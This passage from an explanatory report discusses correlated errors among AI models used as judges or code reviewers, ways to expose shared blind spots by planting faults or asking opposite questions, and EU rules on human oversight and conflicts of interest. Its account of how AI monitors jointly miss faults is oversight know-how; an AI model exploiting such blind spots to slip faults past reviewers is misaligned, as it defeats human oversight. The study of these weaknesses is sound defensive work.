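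n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

So three votes from three companies carried about as much information as 1.4 independent votes. A panel of six leading models and five smaller open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, was equivalent to 3.8. But the weaker judges brought in more mistakes as well as different ones, and the mixed panel didn't always make better decisions. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on general questions, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, and 71.3% of the time on safety questions, compared with 68.0%.

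Changing the type of AI reviewer may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and models built specifically to make judgments. None of these studies used code changes, so the team should plant faults in code changes and measure how often its own reviewers miss the same ones. The test should include human reviewers, because a person and a model may also miss the same faults.

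If two AI reviewers agree on almost everything, the team can look for shared errors by asking them opposite questions. For example, it could ask each model, in separate conversations, whether a change keeps passwords out of the log and whether it writes passwords to the log. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. If both models do this on the same change, the team has found a shared error without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues found that this kind of test exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. In the remaining cases, the models' answers were consistent but wrong, so a model that passes the test may still miss faults.

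### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, education and credit scoring. These rules probably wouldn't cover an ordinary coding tool. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 14* sets out the duties for how companies design the systems, and *Article 26* sets out the duties of the organisations that use them.

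Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, recognise their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It otherwise leaves organisations free to decide how the work is organised.

Neither article requires the overseer to be independent. Under them, a company could appoint the manager who bought a hiring system as its only overseer, even if her bonus depended on the system's success, as long as she had the skills and authority to do the job. Other laws might restrict this.

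The Act comes closest to requiring a second opinion for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. But Recital 73, an explanatory note in the Act (put online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), allows one of the two to be the system's operator. Separate checks make it harder for one person to copy the other, but they don't remove a conflict of interest.

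The Act partly specifies who must be told about a fault. An organisation with reason to think a high-risk system presents a serious risk must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents immediately. The organisation decides which of its own managers should be told first.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, criticise the Act for focusing on technical measures, with little guidance on how organisations should arrange oversight. They worry that too much of the burden will fall on the appointed overseer, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain".

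These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement arrangements.

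EU data protection law is stricter about conflicting roles. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer to check whether they handle personal data lawfully. The officer can be an employee with other duties, but those duties must not create a conflict of interest. The officer reports directly to top management, takes no instructions on how to do the job, and cannot be dismissed for doing it.

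The Court of Justice of the European Union explained the limit in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). An employee of the German company X-FAB was both its data protection officer and the chair of its works council, which represents the staff. The company removed him as officer in 2017 at the request of a state data protection authority, and he sued. The court held that a conflict of interest may exist if an officer's other duties lead him to determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because he must review those independently. It left national courts to decide each case on its facts.

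Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled for X-FAB (*Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter?*, 2023). A works council decides which staff data to request from the employer and how to use it, so its chair typically cannot also be the data protection officer who checks those decisions. The threat of a conflict of interest was enough to justify removing X-FAB's works council chair as data protection officer. The court did not decide whether an ordinary member of the council could do both jobs.

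Under this rule, a claims manager who decides which customer data her AI tool uses, and how, probably could not serve as her insurer's data protection officer. However, the AI Act's oversight duties would not stop her from reviewing the tool's letters.
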